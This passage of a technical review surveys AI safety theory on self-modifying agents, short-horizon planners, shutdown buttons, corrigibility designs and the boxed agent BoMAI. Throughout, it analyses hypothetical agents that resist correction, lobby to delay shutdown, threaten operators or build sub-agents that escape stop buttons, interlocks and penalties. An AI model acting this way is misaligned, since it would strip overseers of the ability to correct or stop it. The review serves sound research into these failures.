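|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, within 0.01 of the best at the start | 0.1% at step 1, 100% from step 67 | 0.01% at step 1, 100% from step 918 | Grows |
| Utility, by 0.01 per step | 2% | 2% | Constant |
| Beliefs, by 0.01 per step | 16.5% | 99.5% | Constant |

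The figures for beliefs are upper limits that may be up to twice too high, but the losses can still be large. Tětek and colleagues construct a world in which one bad observation ends all future utility. A safe action never produces that observation, and a risky one produces it 2% of the time. The agent thinks both produce it 1% of the time, so it may always take the risky one. It then loses about a sixth of the attainable value at γ = 0.9 and about two-thirds at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon therefore slows the decline caused by imperfect choices but increases the loss caused by a faulty model of the world.

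The loss from impatience depends mainly on the ratio, r, of the agent's effective horizon to the correct one. For discount factors close to 1, Tětek and colleagues' formula implies a worst-case loss of about $2^{1-r} - 1$ of the attainable value. The earlier limit of 867 out of 1,000 was for an agent with a tenth of the correct horizon. An agent with half the correct horizon can lose about 41%, and one with a hundredth of it about 99%.

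If an agent has several of these faults, the losses can add up. The constant losses may be larger at first, but if the agent's choices are even slightly imperfect, the growing loss can eventually exceed them.

### Why a perfect maximiser can still build the cheap tool

These theorems do not rule out the warehouse agent, which optimises perfectly and still builds a program that will work against its goals, because they assume that choosing a policy uses no resources and has no effect on the environment.

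Everitt and colleagues assume that utilities and observations depend on what the agent does in the world, not on which policy it names. Under this assumption, choosing a policy that always pursues the original goal takes no more effort than choosing one that diverges at step 500. If a reliable policy does take extra effort, the trade-off between the two tools applies again, and a perfect maximiser may turn itself into an agent that diverges late, just as it may build a tool that does.

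For an ε-optimizer, the tolerance takes the place of the saving. In the example of the idling policies, the agent remains within its tolerance as long as

$$\frac{\gamma^{t-1}}{1-\gamma} \le \varepsilon,$$

where t is the first idle step. This is the condition for building the cheap tool, with ε in place of the cost of reliability. The difference is in the motive. The perfect maximiser accepts a late loss because it gets something for it, while the ε-optimizer may accept one for nothing.

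The theorems also don't measure the harm done by a separate tool that the agent built earlier. They compare the policy in charge at step t with the original policy in the same situation. If the warehouse program has already diverged by then, both policies start from the same bad situation. As long as the agent does the best it can in the ruined warehouse, its loss under the theorems would be zero.

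### How likely the worst case is

Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every ε-optimizer will decline like this. The agent in their example gains nothing by idling after step 66, and a real agent would need some reason to idle. They suspect that more realistic models of error would lead to similar growth over time, but have not proved it. They recommend studying errors as random events instead of assuming the worst case.

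Even when the errors in the utility function are random, the agent's expected loss is still a quarter of the worst case. No similar result is given for imperfect choices, where the outcome probably depends on whether the errors are biased in one direction. An ε-optimizer may accept any policy within its tolerance, so it may choose among them by how easy they are to find or how quickly they run. If policies that fail late are easier to write than policies that never fail, the errors will favour late failure.

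An agent that learns its judgement is imperfect could become more reluctant to change itself. Tětek and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to protect it in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

A more promising approach is to test every change separately. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh data, and adopts it only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough. The designers choose a total risk δ and divide it among the tests, for instance by allowing the kth test a false-acceptance risk of δ/(k(k + 1)). These risks add up to δ over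 an unlimited number of tests, so the chance of ever adopting a version no better than the one it replaces is at most δ.

The division matters because many small risks add up. Wu and colleagues ran a 40-round simulation 2,000 times, and a system that adopted every change that passed a quick screening accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The safer procedure needs more evidence. In a simple version of the test, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many trials. The guarantee also fails if the system can rewrite the test or the record of how much risk it has used.

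Testing of this kind addresses carelessness but not impatience. If the score is the agent's discounted value, a successor that saves effort now and pursues other goals much later can be an improvement by that measure, and should then pass. No amount of data can count against the successor unless the score gives weight to those later steps.

### Limits on self-modification and human correction

Both theorems let the agent adopt any available policy at any step. This makes the result of Everitt and colleagues stronger, since an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong. The same assumption may seem too pessimistic in the theorem of Tětek and colleagues, because the agent can decline only if it can reach the bad policies, but they reply that a capable agent might combine many small changes into almost any change over time.

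*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines a related restriction for systems that learn from data. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough data from any source, a system will probably do nearly as well as the best predictor available to it. The paper proves that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the predictors the system can reach. It proposes accepting a change only if the new version beats the old one on validation data by a set margin and stays below a cap on complexity.

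*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an automatic test must always finish and either approve or reject a proposed new program, it cannot approve all the real improvements and nothing else. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0, and the current program is bad. A proposed program can run the test on itself, then output 0 if the test approves it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. A more limited test can run each of a finite list of candidates for a fixed time and compare their scores over that time. But the paper also constructs a chain of changes in which every change raises this limited score and lowers the true one. The program can therefore get worse without discounting or careless choices, even when every comparison over the fixed period is exact.

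Tětek and colleagues also leave out human correction. In the first numerical example, people who noticed the loss at step 45 would still have nine-tenths of the value at that point left to save, if the agent let them intervene. But the property that protects a perfect maximiser's goals also makes it resist correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change that function.

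*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way around an optimal agent's resistance to correction. It starts with a goal that places no value on its own preservation and constructs a modified goal under which the agent accepts updates. If the environment treats the two goals alike except in how likely they are to survive, some optimal policy for the modified goal performs as well at the original task. However, an agent that is only nearly optimal might still overlook a small, late loss of its willingness to accept updates.

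Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does allow for imperfect choices, and includes both a human with an off switch and an agent that can create sub-agents. The agent has five separate objectives, weighted so that safety comes before the task: deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Every sub-agent receives the same five. Nayebi then limits the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step at any time in T rounds. That limit contains the factor

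$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}},$$

so the growth that Tětek and colleagues found returns even with a human present.

The theorem also requires the safety margins between the objectives to exceed a threshold that rises with γ. It follows from Nayebi's definitions that the margins can exceed this threshold only if γ is below 1/11, so the agent must care about little beyond the present step. At that value, the factor for ten rounds is about 2.6 billion, so the guarantee is informative only if the agent's errors are extremely small. The guarantee is an upper limit on the risk, so it doesn't show that such agents would fail, but it offers little assurance about an agent that plans even a few steps ahead.

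## A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and builds sub-agents

An agent with a receding horizon gives no weight to anything more than N steps away, so a later loss, however large, does not affect its choices until that loss is within N steps. By then the agent may be unable to prevent it. A geometric discounter, by contrast, gives even the distant future a little weight, so a large enough loss can still change what it does now.

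### Holtman's short time horizon agent

Koen Holtman gives a precise design for such an agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. The agent records what follows each action it takes in the real world and uses the record to learn a model that predicts the next state. At every step, it uses this model to build a simulated "planning world" that starts from the present state and ends after N steps. It finds the policy that would collect the most reward in the simulation and takes that policy's first action in the real world. Holtman calls this planning counterfactual because the simulation is deliberately inaccurate. The real world continues after N steps, and the agent keeps acting in it indefinitely.

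Holtman claims that if humans ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness, presumably by preparing something that would take effect only after N steps. Holtman counts this as a third safety benefit of the design, besides easier oversight and protection from mistakes in how the reward function values the far future.

An agent that plans only N steps ahead will never develop new capabilities whose benefits all come after more than N steps, which is supposed to make oversight easier. But it still has reason to build a sub-agent whose benefits within N steps outweigh the resources used to build it, and that sub-agent may keep running long after those N steps.

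### A tool that pays off within the window

Holtman discusses the short horizon and the problem of sub-agents in separate parts of the paper and does not connect them. Together, the two discussions suggest that a short-horizon planner might build a sub-agent that later does harm. This inference and the following example are this report's own.

Suppose N = 10, and at step 0 the planner can build a tool for free. The tool earns 1 at each of steps 0 to 9 and loses 5 at every step after that. The planner can stop it only at step 1, which would end both the gains and the losses.

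| Step | Steps in view | Gains in view | Losses in view | Total | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–9 | 10 | 0 | +10 | Builds the tool |
| 1 | 1–10 | 9 | 5 | +4 | Leaves it running |
| 2 | 2–11 | 8 | 10 | −2 | Would stop it, but cannot |
| 10 | 10–19 | 0 | 50 | −50 | Would stop it, but cannot |

At step 1 the planner's forecast includes the first loss, but the nine remaining gains outweigh it, so the planner doesn't use its only chance to stop the tool. One step later it would stop the tool, but no longer can. After 100 steps the tool has produced gains of 10 and losses of 450. The planner's forecasts were correct throughout, and each choice was the best one over the ten steps it looked ahead.

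A planner with N = 11 would have stopped this tool in time, because at step 1 it would have counted losses of 10 against gains of 9. But a longer window can also fail if the tool diverges later. If the losses began at step 11, the ten-step planner would count no losses at step 1 and would leave the tool running, even if the tool later lost a million per step. A geometric discounter with the same effective horizon (γ = 0.9) would do better with the original tool. At step 0 it would value the gains at about 6.5 and the endless losses at about 17.4, so it would plan to stop the tool at step 1.

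Foreseeing its own regret would not keep the planner out of this trap. At step 0 it gives no weight to the losses, so its only objection to a later change of mind would be the gains it would miss. Suppose the one chance to stop the tool came at step 2. The planner would stop the tool then, and would give up eight gains that it had counted on at step 0. A planner that foresaw this would accept a loss of up to 8 at step 0 to remove the off switch. Holtman's agent would not, because each of its plans assumes that it will carry the plan through to the end. A more sophisticated planner with the same horizon could be more dangerous in this respect.

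Sub-agents also weaken the other two benefits. A mistake in the reward function about the far future has no effect on the planner's aims today, but a sub-agent it builds today may still bring about the event that the designers misjudged. People fighting the planner could exploit its short-sightedness, but a sub-agent that plans further ahead would not share this weakness. The planner has no reason to avoid building such a sub-agent if the sub-agent performs well for the next N steps.

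### Why an agent with a stop button may leave it out of what it builds

The harm in the example lasts because nobody can stop the tool after step 1. The designers could give the planner a stop button, but pressing it would not necessarily stop the tool. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) identified this problem in *Corrigibility*, where they introduced the idea of a corrigible AI system, one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed its button, would not try to prevent or cause a press, and would otherwise pursue its normal goal. They also required that it have an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only to the extent that those also obey shutdown commands.

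The method they examined, utility indifference, fails this last requirement. The agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which rewards it for shutting down fully. After its first action a, it receives

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if someone does,} \end{cases}$$

where f(a) is a compensating payment,

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

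The compensation makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But the compensation also makes up for any harm that the agent's creations do after a press.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. With illustrative numbers, suppose software with no stop function is worth 100 if nobody presses the button and −1,000 if someone does, because the machines keep moving. A version with a stop function takes slightly longer to write, and is worth 99 without a press and 0 with one. After a press, the compensating term adds 1,100 to the value of the first version and 99 to the value of the second. The first is therefore worth 100 to the agent whether or not the button is pressed, and the second is worth 99, so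 the agent writes the unstoppable software even if a press is very likely. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not accept even the smallest loss under $U_N$ to avoid a loss under $U_S$, however large.

The agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls a similar effect bureaucratic blindness. In one simulation, people are about to switch an agent from making petrol cars to making electric ones. The agent knows exactly when this will happen, yet just beforehand it interrupts production to add petrol-car capacity that it never uses. An indifferent agent that also planned only N steps ahead would have two separate reasons to neglect an off switch, because it would ignore both what its present goal would lose once people intervene and anything that happens after N steps.

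Soares and colleagues doubt there is an easy remedy. They ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its creations stoppable, and point out that "at all costs" is the wrong answer, because the agent might then waste a lot of resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. They also object to simply penalising the agent for building things without shutdown buttons, because it would still want what the penalty forbids and have an incentive to look for cases the penalty's definition missed.

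### Sub-agents in a simulated car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* attributes part of the 2015 result to a simplified model that places the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can change it. When the reward function is inside the world, an indifferent agent does have an incentive to protect its shutdown goal. Holtman separately tests whether such an agent builds sub-agents that can be stopped, using another version of the car factory.

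The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Once people press a button, it loses 2 for each petrol car instead. It can add a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that makes only petrol cars. It can give this sub-agent a stop function without any extra penalty.

An agent with no correction builds the stoppable line, because it expects to lose reward after the press, but it also diverts production into lobbying people to delay the press. An agent with an indifference correction does not lobby, but it has no preference between the two lines. Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 for every step at which an agent with the post-button goal could no longer achieve a set minimum of reward. The agent then reliably builds the stoppable line and still does not lobby. With only 90% of the indifference correction instead, the agent gives enough weight to what follows the press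 to build the stoppable line, but it also lobbies a little.

Because the reward function counts finished cars, a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines can run forever without triggering the penalty. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* proposes some remedies, such as making stoppable components cheaper on the open market or penalising unstoppable sub-agents directly. The second remedy would require definitions of "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. For example, if the agent had founded and subsidised a hobby club whose members build petrol engines, it is unclear whether stopping should mean ending the subsidy or disbanding the club.

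The paper ultimately relies on an incentive that Holtman expects to arise without special design. An agent in an unpredictable world is unsure which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it should prefer sub-agents that it can stop and redirect, even if they take more resources. This is plausible for a patient agent, but the incentive seems much weaker to me for a short-horizon planner, which values the ability to redirect a sub-agent only if it expects to use that ability within N steps. In the ten-step example, an off switch that worked at any time would be worth nothing to the planner at step 0, when it designs the tool, but would be worth 5 at step 1, because the planner could collect the nine remaining gains and avoid the loss at step 10.

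### A limit on the agent's power

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also describes an agent with three safety interlocks, mechanisms that stop a machine under certain conditions. One is a stop button, and another stops the agent after a fixed running time. The last stops it when

$$\mathcal{U}_p > U_{\max},$$

where $\mathcal{U}_p$ is the total reward that the agent expects in its planning world and $U_{\max}$ is a limit chosen by the designers. Holtman treats expected reward as a measure of power, whether that power comes from intelligence, resources or anything else. The purpose is to stop an agent that is improving so quickly that people would not have time to react.

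The planning world contains none of these interlocks, so the agent plans as if they did not exist and has no direct incentive to disable them. It also has nothing to gain by building them into a sub-agent, because they would only make the sub-agent less useful in the planning world.

The power limit gives some protection against sub-agents, because $\mathcal{U}_p$ includes the reward that the agent expects from their work. If a planned sub-agent would make the two agents together too powerful, the interlock can stop the main agent before it finishes building the sub-agent. But if they pass the limit only after the sub-agent has started running, the interlock stops the main agent and the sub-agent carries on. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping every sub-agent in an emergency as unsolved.

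Holtman notes that a single agent could combine the short horizon with the interlocks, but does not work out how the combination would handle sub-agents. If the same N-step simulation were used both to plan and to estimate power, the interlock would not detect any growth in power after N steps. Designers could avoid this by using a short simulation to choose actions and a longer one to estimate power.

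The interlock has another weakness, which seems to me more serious and which a longer simulation would not fix. It measures power to achieve the main agent's goal, so a sub-agent that becomes powerful in pursuit of something else does not raise $\mathcal{U}_p$ and may lower it. In the ten-step example, a long simulation run at step 2 would forecast heavy losses, which the interlock would count as a loss of power. The interlock is better suited to a sub-agent that keeps the main agent's goal and pursues it too effectively.

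### Attempts to extend shutdown to sub-agents

One alternative to adding a stop button is to build a system that learns what people want and acts accordingly. If it understood that people wanted to be able to shut down its sub-agents, it might build them that way without a special rule. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that this is not a substitute for a working button. A shutdown button is supposed to work when other safeguards have failed, but a system that cannot represent people's preferences correctly may fail all the shutdown requirements the paper considers, including the one about sub-agents.

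*Corrigibility Transformation* extends its method to all agents descended from the original one. The transformed agent has a discount factor of 0, so formally it maximizes only its reward for the present step. But its reward for each action is a forecast of how much that action would advance the original goal, which may be long-term. It may therefore build successors for the same long-term reasons as an agent with the original goal.

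The extension has two parts. First, the agent makes its forecasts as if it could refuse updates, including shutdown, for itself and all its descendants without losing anything, so a sub-agent no longer looks less valuable because people might correct it. Second, the agent receives a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that lacks the same property. The first part removes one motive for building unstoppable sub-agents, but another remains if they take fewer resources to make. The agent would then benefit from finding a way to build one without incurring the penalty. Soares and colleagues had this concern about penalties in general.

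The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming a known list of all the actions that create such agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests that, in the short term, the list could be the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This list would miss a sub-agent that was an ordinary program, such as the control software for heavy machinery that Soares and colleagues imagine. The experiments in *Corrigibility Transformation* cover shutdown, goal updates and attempts to evade a monitor, but not the creation of new agents.

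Nayebi's rule that every sub-agent inherits its parent's five objectives solves the problem only if no sub-agent can arise without inheriting them. Nayebi also considers agents that someone has altered, and proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, but like planning over a limited number of steps, it misses whatever happens later. A check of only the first ten steps of the tool in the example would find nothing wrong with it.

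*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is about how to design an agent that does not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It does not cover successors, and it leaves a further requirement, that people remain able to shut the system down as it evolves, outside its scope. An agent could fully meet the narrower requirement and still build a sub-agent that ignores every shutdown request.

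## An agent sealed in a room whose interest ends with the episode

Designers could also leave an agent's planning unrestricted but cut it off from everything it might build with. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019; presented at AAAI 2020) describes such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent seeks only reward in the current episode, which it spends locked in a room with a human operator.

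The design addresses a failure that Cohen and colleagues expect of any sufficiently capable reinforcement learner. Such an agent could get more reward by seizing control of the reward process than by doing its task, so it would have a reason to seek power over people.

### Why a fixed end is not enough

An episode of BoMAI lasts m steps, and the agent weights their rewards equally. If it builds a tool that diverges at step T and then loses ℓ per step, the loss it counts is (m − T)ℓ when T comes before the end, and zero otherwise. It therefore builds the cheap tool whenever the saving c satisfies

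$$c > \ell \cdot \max(m - T,\, 0).$$

If the divergence comes after the episode, any positive saving is enough, however large the later loss.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.6 at each. At step 20 it could give up 5 units of reward to launch a program on the internet that would raise its reward to 1 per step for the remaining 80 steps. Launching the program gives the agent a net gain of 0.4 × 80 − 5 = 27, so it does so even if the program will do enormous damage from step 100 onward. Since the agent will not weigh that damage, designers have to prevent the program from increasing the agent's reward within the episode.

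### What the room adds

BoMAI's only actions are short texts that appear on a screen. The operator reads them, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door first ends the episode, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

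In the example, the agent can no longer launch the program itself. It could send the operator out to launch it at step 20, but the episode would end before the program started, so the agent would lose the 48 units of reward it expected from the remaining steps and gain nothing. It could instead wait and have the operator launch the program after step 100, but by then all of its rewards are fixed. The program cannot increase the agent's reward in either case, so the agent has no reason to want it.

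Sealing the room would not be enough if the agent cared about later episodes. A program launched between episodes might, for example, raise the next episode's total reward from 60 to 100. An agent that counted both episodes would value the program at 40 and try to persuade the operator to launch it. BoMAI counts only the current episode, so it values the program at zero. This safeguard depends on the agent ignoring later episodes, which cooperation between episodes or side effects of training could undermine.

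Cohen and colleagues also sketch how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus. They judge that the operator would face much less danger than a coal miner or an astronaut, and that a nation or a large company could afford to build it. They consider vibrations through the solid supports the hardest leak to stop, and leave part of that problem open.

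### What "unambitious" means

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call an act instrumentally useful if it could help an agent attain its goal. They call an agent unambitious if no act that affects the outside world is instrumentally useful to it. Such an agent may still want power inside the room, including power over the operator.

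Unambitiousness is a weaker property than harmlessness, because an unambitious agent has no motive either to cause or to avoid harm outside the room. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the online post that presented the algorithm for comment, claimed that the algorithm would be "benign" in the limit. The claim later became "unambitious", because that was what the proof established.

### How BoMAI learns, and how well

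BoMAI does not start with a correct picture of its situation. It considers a huge set of world models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. At the start of an episode it selects the single most probable model, $\hat\nu$, and follows the policy that maximises

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu}\big[\,r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{m-1}\,\big],$$

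the expected reward for that episode alone.

To learn about actions it would not choose itself, BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. It does so with probability

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the amount of information it expects to gain from the mentor's episode, about both the world and the mentor's way of acting, and η is a constant.

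The results about intelligence assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities BoMAI considers, and that its initial uncertainty is finite. Cohen and colleagues then prove that the expected sum of all the $p_i^2$ is finite, because BoMAI has a finite amount to learn. Calls to the mentor become rare but need not stop. If $p_i$ fell like 1/i, for example, BoMAI would call the mentor about 14 times in the first million episodes and would keep calling at ever longer intervals. BoMAI's predictions also become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's, so any shortfall in its expected reward per episode, compared with the mentor's, tends to zero with probability 1.

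Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because the result holds for any task the operator rewards. They expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor but do not prove it. They describe the algorithm as "wildly intractable" because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

### A world model in which outside events affect the reward

The room removes the motive to affect the outside world only if the agent understands how the room works. Rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and someone could change them after the door opens, so BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever the memory ends up containing rather than what the operator entered. If nobody has tampered with the memory, either belief fits all the evidence.

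The mistaken belief would again give the agent a reason to build successors outside the room. Suppose it expects a total of 60 from an honest episode, and thinks it could persuade the operator to start a process with a 10% chance of later rewriting the record to 100. The attempt raises its expected total to 64. If the attempt took no effort, an agent that averaged over its world models would find it worthwhile even if it gave the mistaken model a probability of only 1%. BoMAI acts only on its most probable model, so it makes the attempt only if that model is the mistaken one.

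To prevent that, Cohen and colleagues penalise models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each model is a program with two working tapes. One is unlimited, but the program can move along it only between episodes. The other has ℓ cells and is available during the episode, when the program has to produce the rewards. Each additional cell multiplies the model's prior probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. A correct model can wait until the door opens to compute what happened in the outside world. A model in which the agent's words affect its reward through the outside world has to compute those outside effects before it outputs the reward, using the tape whose cells are penalised. The 2021 version also penalises the program's internal states, because doubling their number adds as much memory as one more cell.

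The safety theorem needs a second assumption, that any sufficiently accurate model in which the current episode's rewards depend on outside consequences of its actions uses more memory during the episode than the true model. Calling a model benign if it has no such dependence, the theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode onward, } \hat\nu \text{ is always benign}\big) = 1.$$

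The proof combines three facts: BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate, models that are accurate but not benign need more memory than the true model, and a small enough β makes it very likely that BoMAI eventually stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one.

The evidence for the assumption about memory is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They took ten simulated control tasks and, for each, found the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. Larger environments generally went with wider networks, from 8 units to 1,600. But two versions of a walking task with environments of the same size needed 400 and 1,600 units, so difficulty seems to matter as well. They also found no data on the kind of comparison the assumption is about, between a room and the same room plus its surroundings.

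The theorem does not provide a usable value of β either. Suppose the prior gives the true program a share of one in a billion before the memory penalty. For the proof to guarantee a failure probability below 1%, β must then be about $10^{-11}$ or less. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, its prior probability is below $10^{-11{,}000}$, and the proven limit on the sum of the $p_i^2$ exceeds $10^{11{,}000}$ times η. This limit may be extremely loose, but it offers no assurance about any number of episodes people could run.

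### Before the guarantee applies

The guarantee begins at some unknown episode, and successors make the episodes before it more dangerous. If a faulty world model leads BoMAI to persuade an operator to build a lasting machine after episode 3, the machine will still exist when the model becomes benign at episode 3,000.

Cohen and colleagues have only an informal answer, which they call hand-waving. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door brings no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. People can also teach it this repeatedly during the mentor's episodes. The argument is plausible for plans that would bring new rewards after the door opens. It is less convincing for tampering with the record of past rewards, because an agent could be certain that it will receive nothing new after the door opens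 and still predict that someone might change the rewards already recorded.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* wanted either a guarantee that covers every episode or a cap on the total damage, because the argument that BoMAI eventually becomes benign assumes that people get through the earlier episodes safely. The commenter also suggested that alien superintelligences might effectively control BoMAI before it became benign. Its set of world models includes every computable world, and some of those worlds could contain intelligent beings who try to influence the predictions of anyone using the model. If its assumptions hold, the theorem eventually rules out this influence, but it does not limit what the beings could do before then.

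### Successors inside the room and advice that leaves it

The room contains little that BoMAI could use to build a successor. The glass box holds the operator and some clothes, and the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The operator is the exception, because BoMAI has a strong incentive to influence the person who enters its rewards, and that influence continues after the door opens.

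BoMAI could, for instance, threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat once the episode ended, since it has no interest in what happens after that. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that a threat of global catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to BoMAI. The reply works best if the operator recognises the threat. They note that the operator may also serve as BoMAI's agent without knowing it, and that the only sure protection against this is to ignore everything BoMAI wrote during the episode.

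Ordinary advice carries a similar risk, even without a threat. Suppose the operator asks for a design for the warehouse program, and BoMAI can offer one that will stay reliable or one that will diverge after a year. If the operator would give the reliable design a reward of 0.90 and the diverging one 0.91, because the diverging one is simpler or easier to explain, BoMAI offers that one, and the operator takes it outside and builds it. BoMAI needs no ambition beyond the episode for this to happen. The theorem does not rule it out, because the divergence comes too late to affect the reward.

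Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI will aim for convincing answers, which need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can experiment until the answers improve. After one proposal fails, a team could take the next one into the room and ask BoMAI for the best argument that this one will fail too. This is reasonable for a faulty cancer treatment, which doctors can stop using, but the team might not get a second attempt if the proposal is a program that becomes impossible to stop before anyone notices the fault.

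Cohen and colleagues describe two variants meant to produce better answers. One puts two myopic agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. If the room were not sealed, either debater could gain by getting the judge to build another AI that would take over and settle the debate in that debater's favour. Sealing the room removes this motive because both debaters lose if the door opens early.

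The other variant receives no reward and tries to improve the operator's forecasts. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability q that it will happen. The agent aims for a high expected score, which is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. The event could be the failure of the warehouse program a year from now, so unlike ordinary BoMAI, this agent can have a reason to make late divergence clear to the operator. It predicts outcomes as if its own actions could not affect them, so it has no incentive to rig them. But the room is still necessary, because otherwise the agent could improve its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

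### What the design costs

BoMAI cannot act outside the room during an episode, so it cannot run an experiment, look something up or correct a plan as events unfold. Work that takes longer than an operator can stay in a sealed room has to be split across episodes, and the agent will not plan across them. The operator can bring in data and carry out proposals, so the design suits tasks whose output a person can judge on the spot, such as writing a research proposal or an argument. It does not suit running a factory, the kind of long-term work for which Carlsmith expects the strongest demand.

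The human mentor is a smaller burden. Many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, and their owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the results, although they would then lose the guarantee of further improvement. The restriction on acting outside the room cannot be relaxed in the same way, because if BoMAI could send out even one instruction and benefit from the result before the episode ended, it would again have a reason to build a successor outside.

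## Myopic agents that gain by creating agents that are not myopic

BoMAI's sealed room works only if the agent ignores later episodes. Giving those episodes no weight may not be enough, because the agent's choices also depend on its decision theory, the rule it uses to judge what follows from each option. Under some decision theories, an agent with γ = 0 makes sacrifices that benefit later agents. Under others it does not, but it can gain by building or becoming an agent that does.

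### Why an agent with γ = 0 might not press the button

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button problem in which pressing the button earns an agent 1 now and reduces the reward of the next episode's agent by 10. The reward of an agent with γ = 0 therefore depends on the previous agent's action as well as its own.

| | Previous agent refrained | Previous agent pressed |
|---|---|---|
| This agent refrains | 0 | −10 |
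| This agent presses | 1 | −9 |

Pressing is worth 1 more than not pressing in either column, and nothing the agent does now can change what the previous agent did. An agent that considers only what its action causes will therefore press.

But the previous agent probably ran the same program and faced the same choice. If this agent's reasoning leads it to press, the previous agent's probably did too. The agent therefore compares −9, its reward if both press, with 0, its reward if both refrain, and it refrains. In this kind of reasoning, called superrationality, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, and cooperates with them without communicating. The agent refrains because agents that refrain tend to have had predecessors that refrained, not because it gives any weight to the next episode.

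Refraining can be the better choice even if the agents resemble each other only weakly. If this agent thinks there is a probability q that its predecessor made the same choice, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth −10(1 − q). Refraining is better whenever q is above 0.55, which is only slightly above chance.

Cooperation can break down if every agent knows its place in the sequence. The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains nothing by not pressing. The second can predict that the first pressed, so it gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every later agent. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that expect to have predecessors but do not know how many.

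Uncertainty about the time step can also stop an agent from pressing, even if it ignores its resemblance to other agents. When only presses after step 1,000 carry the penalty, the agent refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step. An agent that knew only that the run lasted 1,112 steps, and thought it was equally likely to be at any of them, would refrain at every step, including the first 1,000, when it could have taken the reward without the penalty.

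Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they do not know which position they will occupy. In their example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. If the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions before assigning rewards, each player's expected reward when only one defects is 0.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even for a player that cares only about its own immediate reward.

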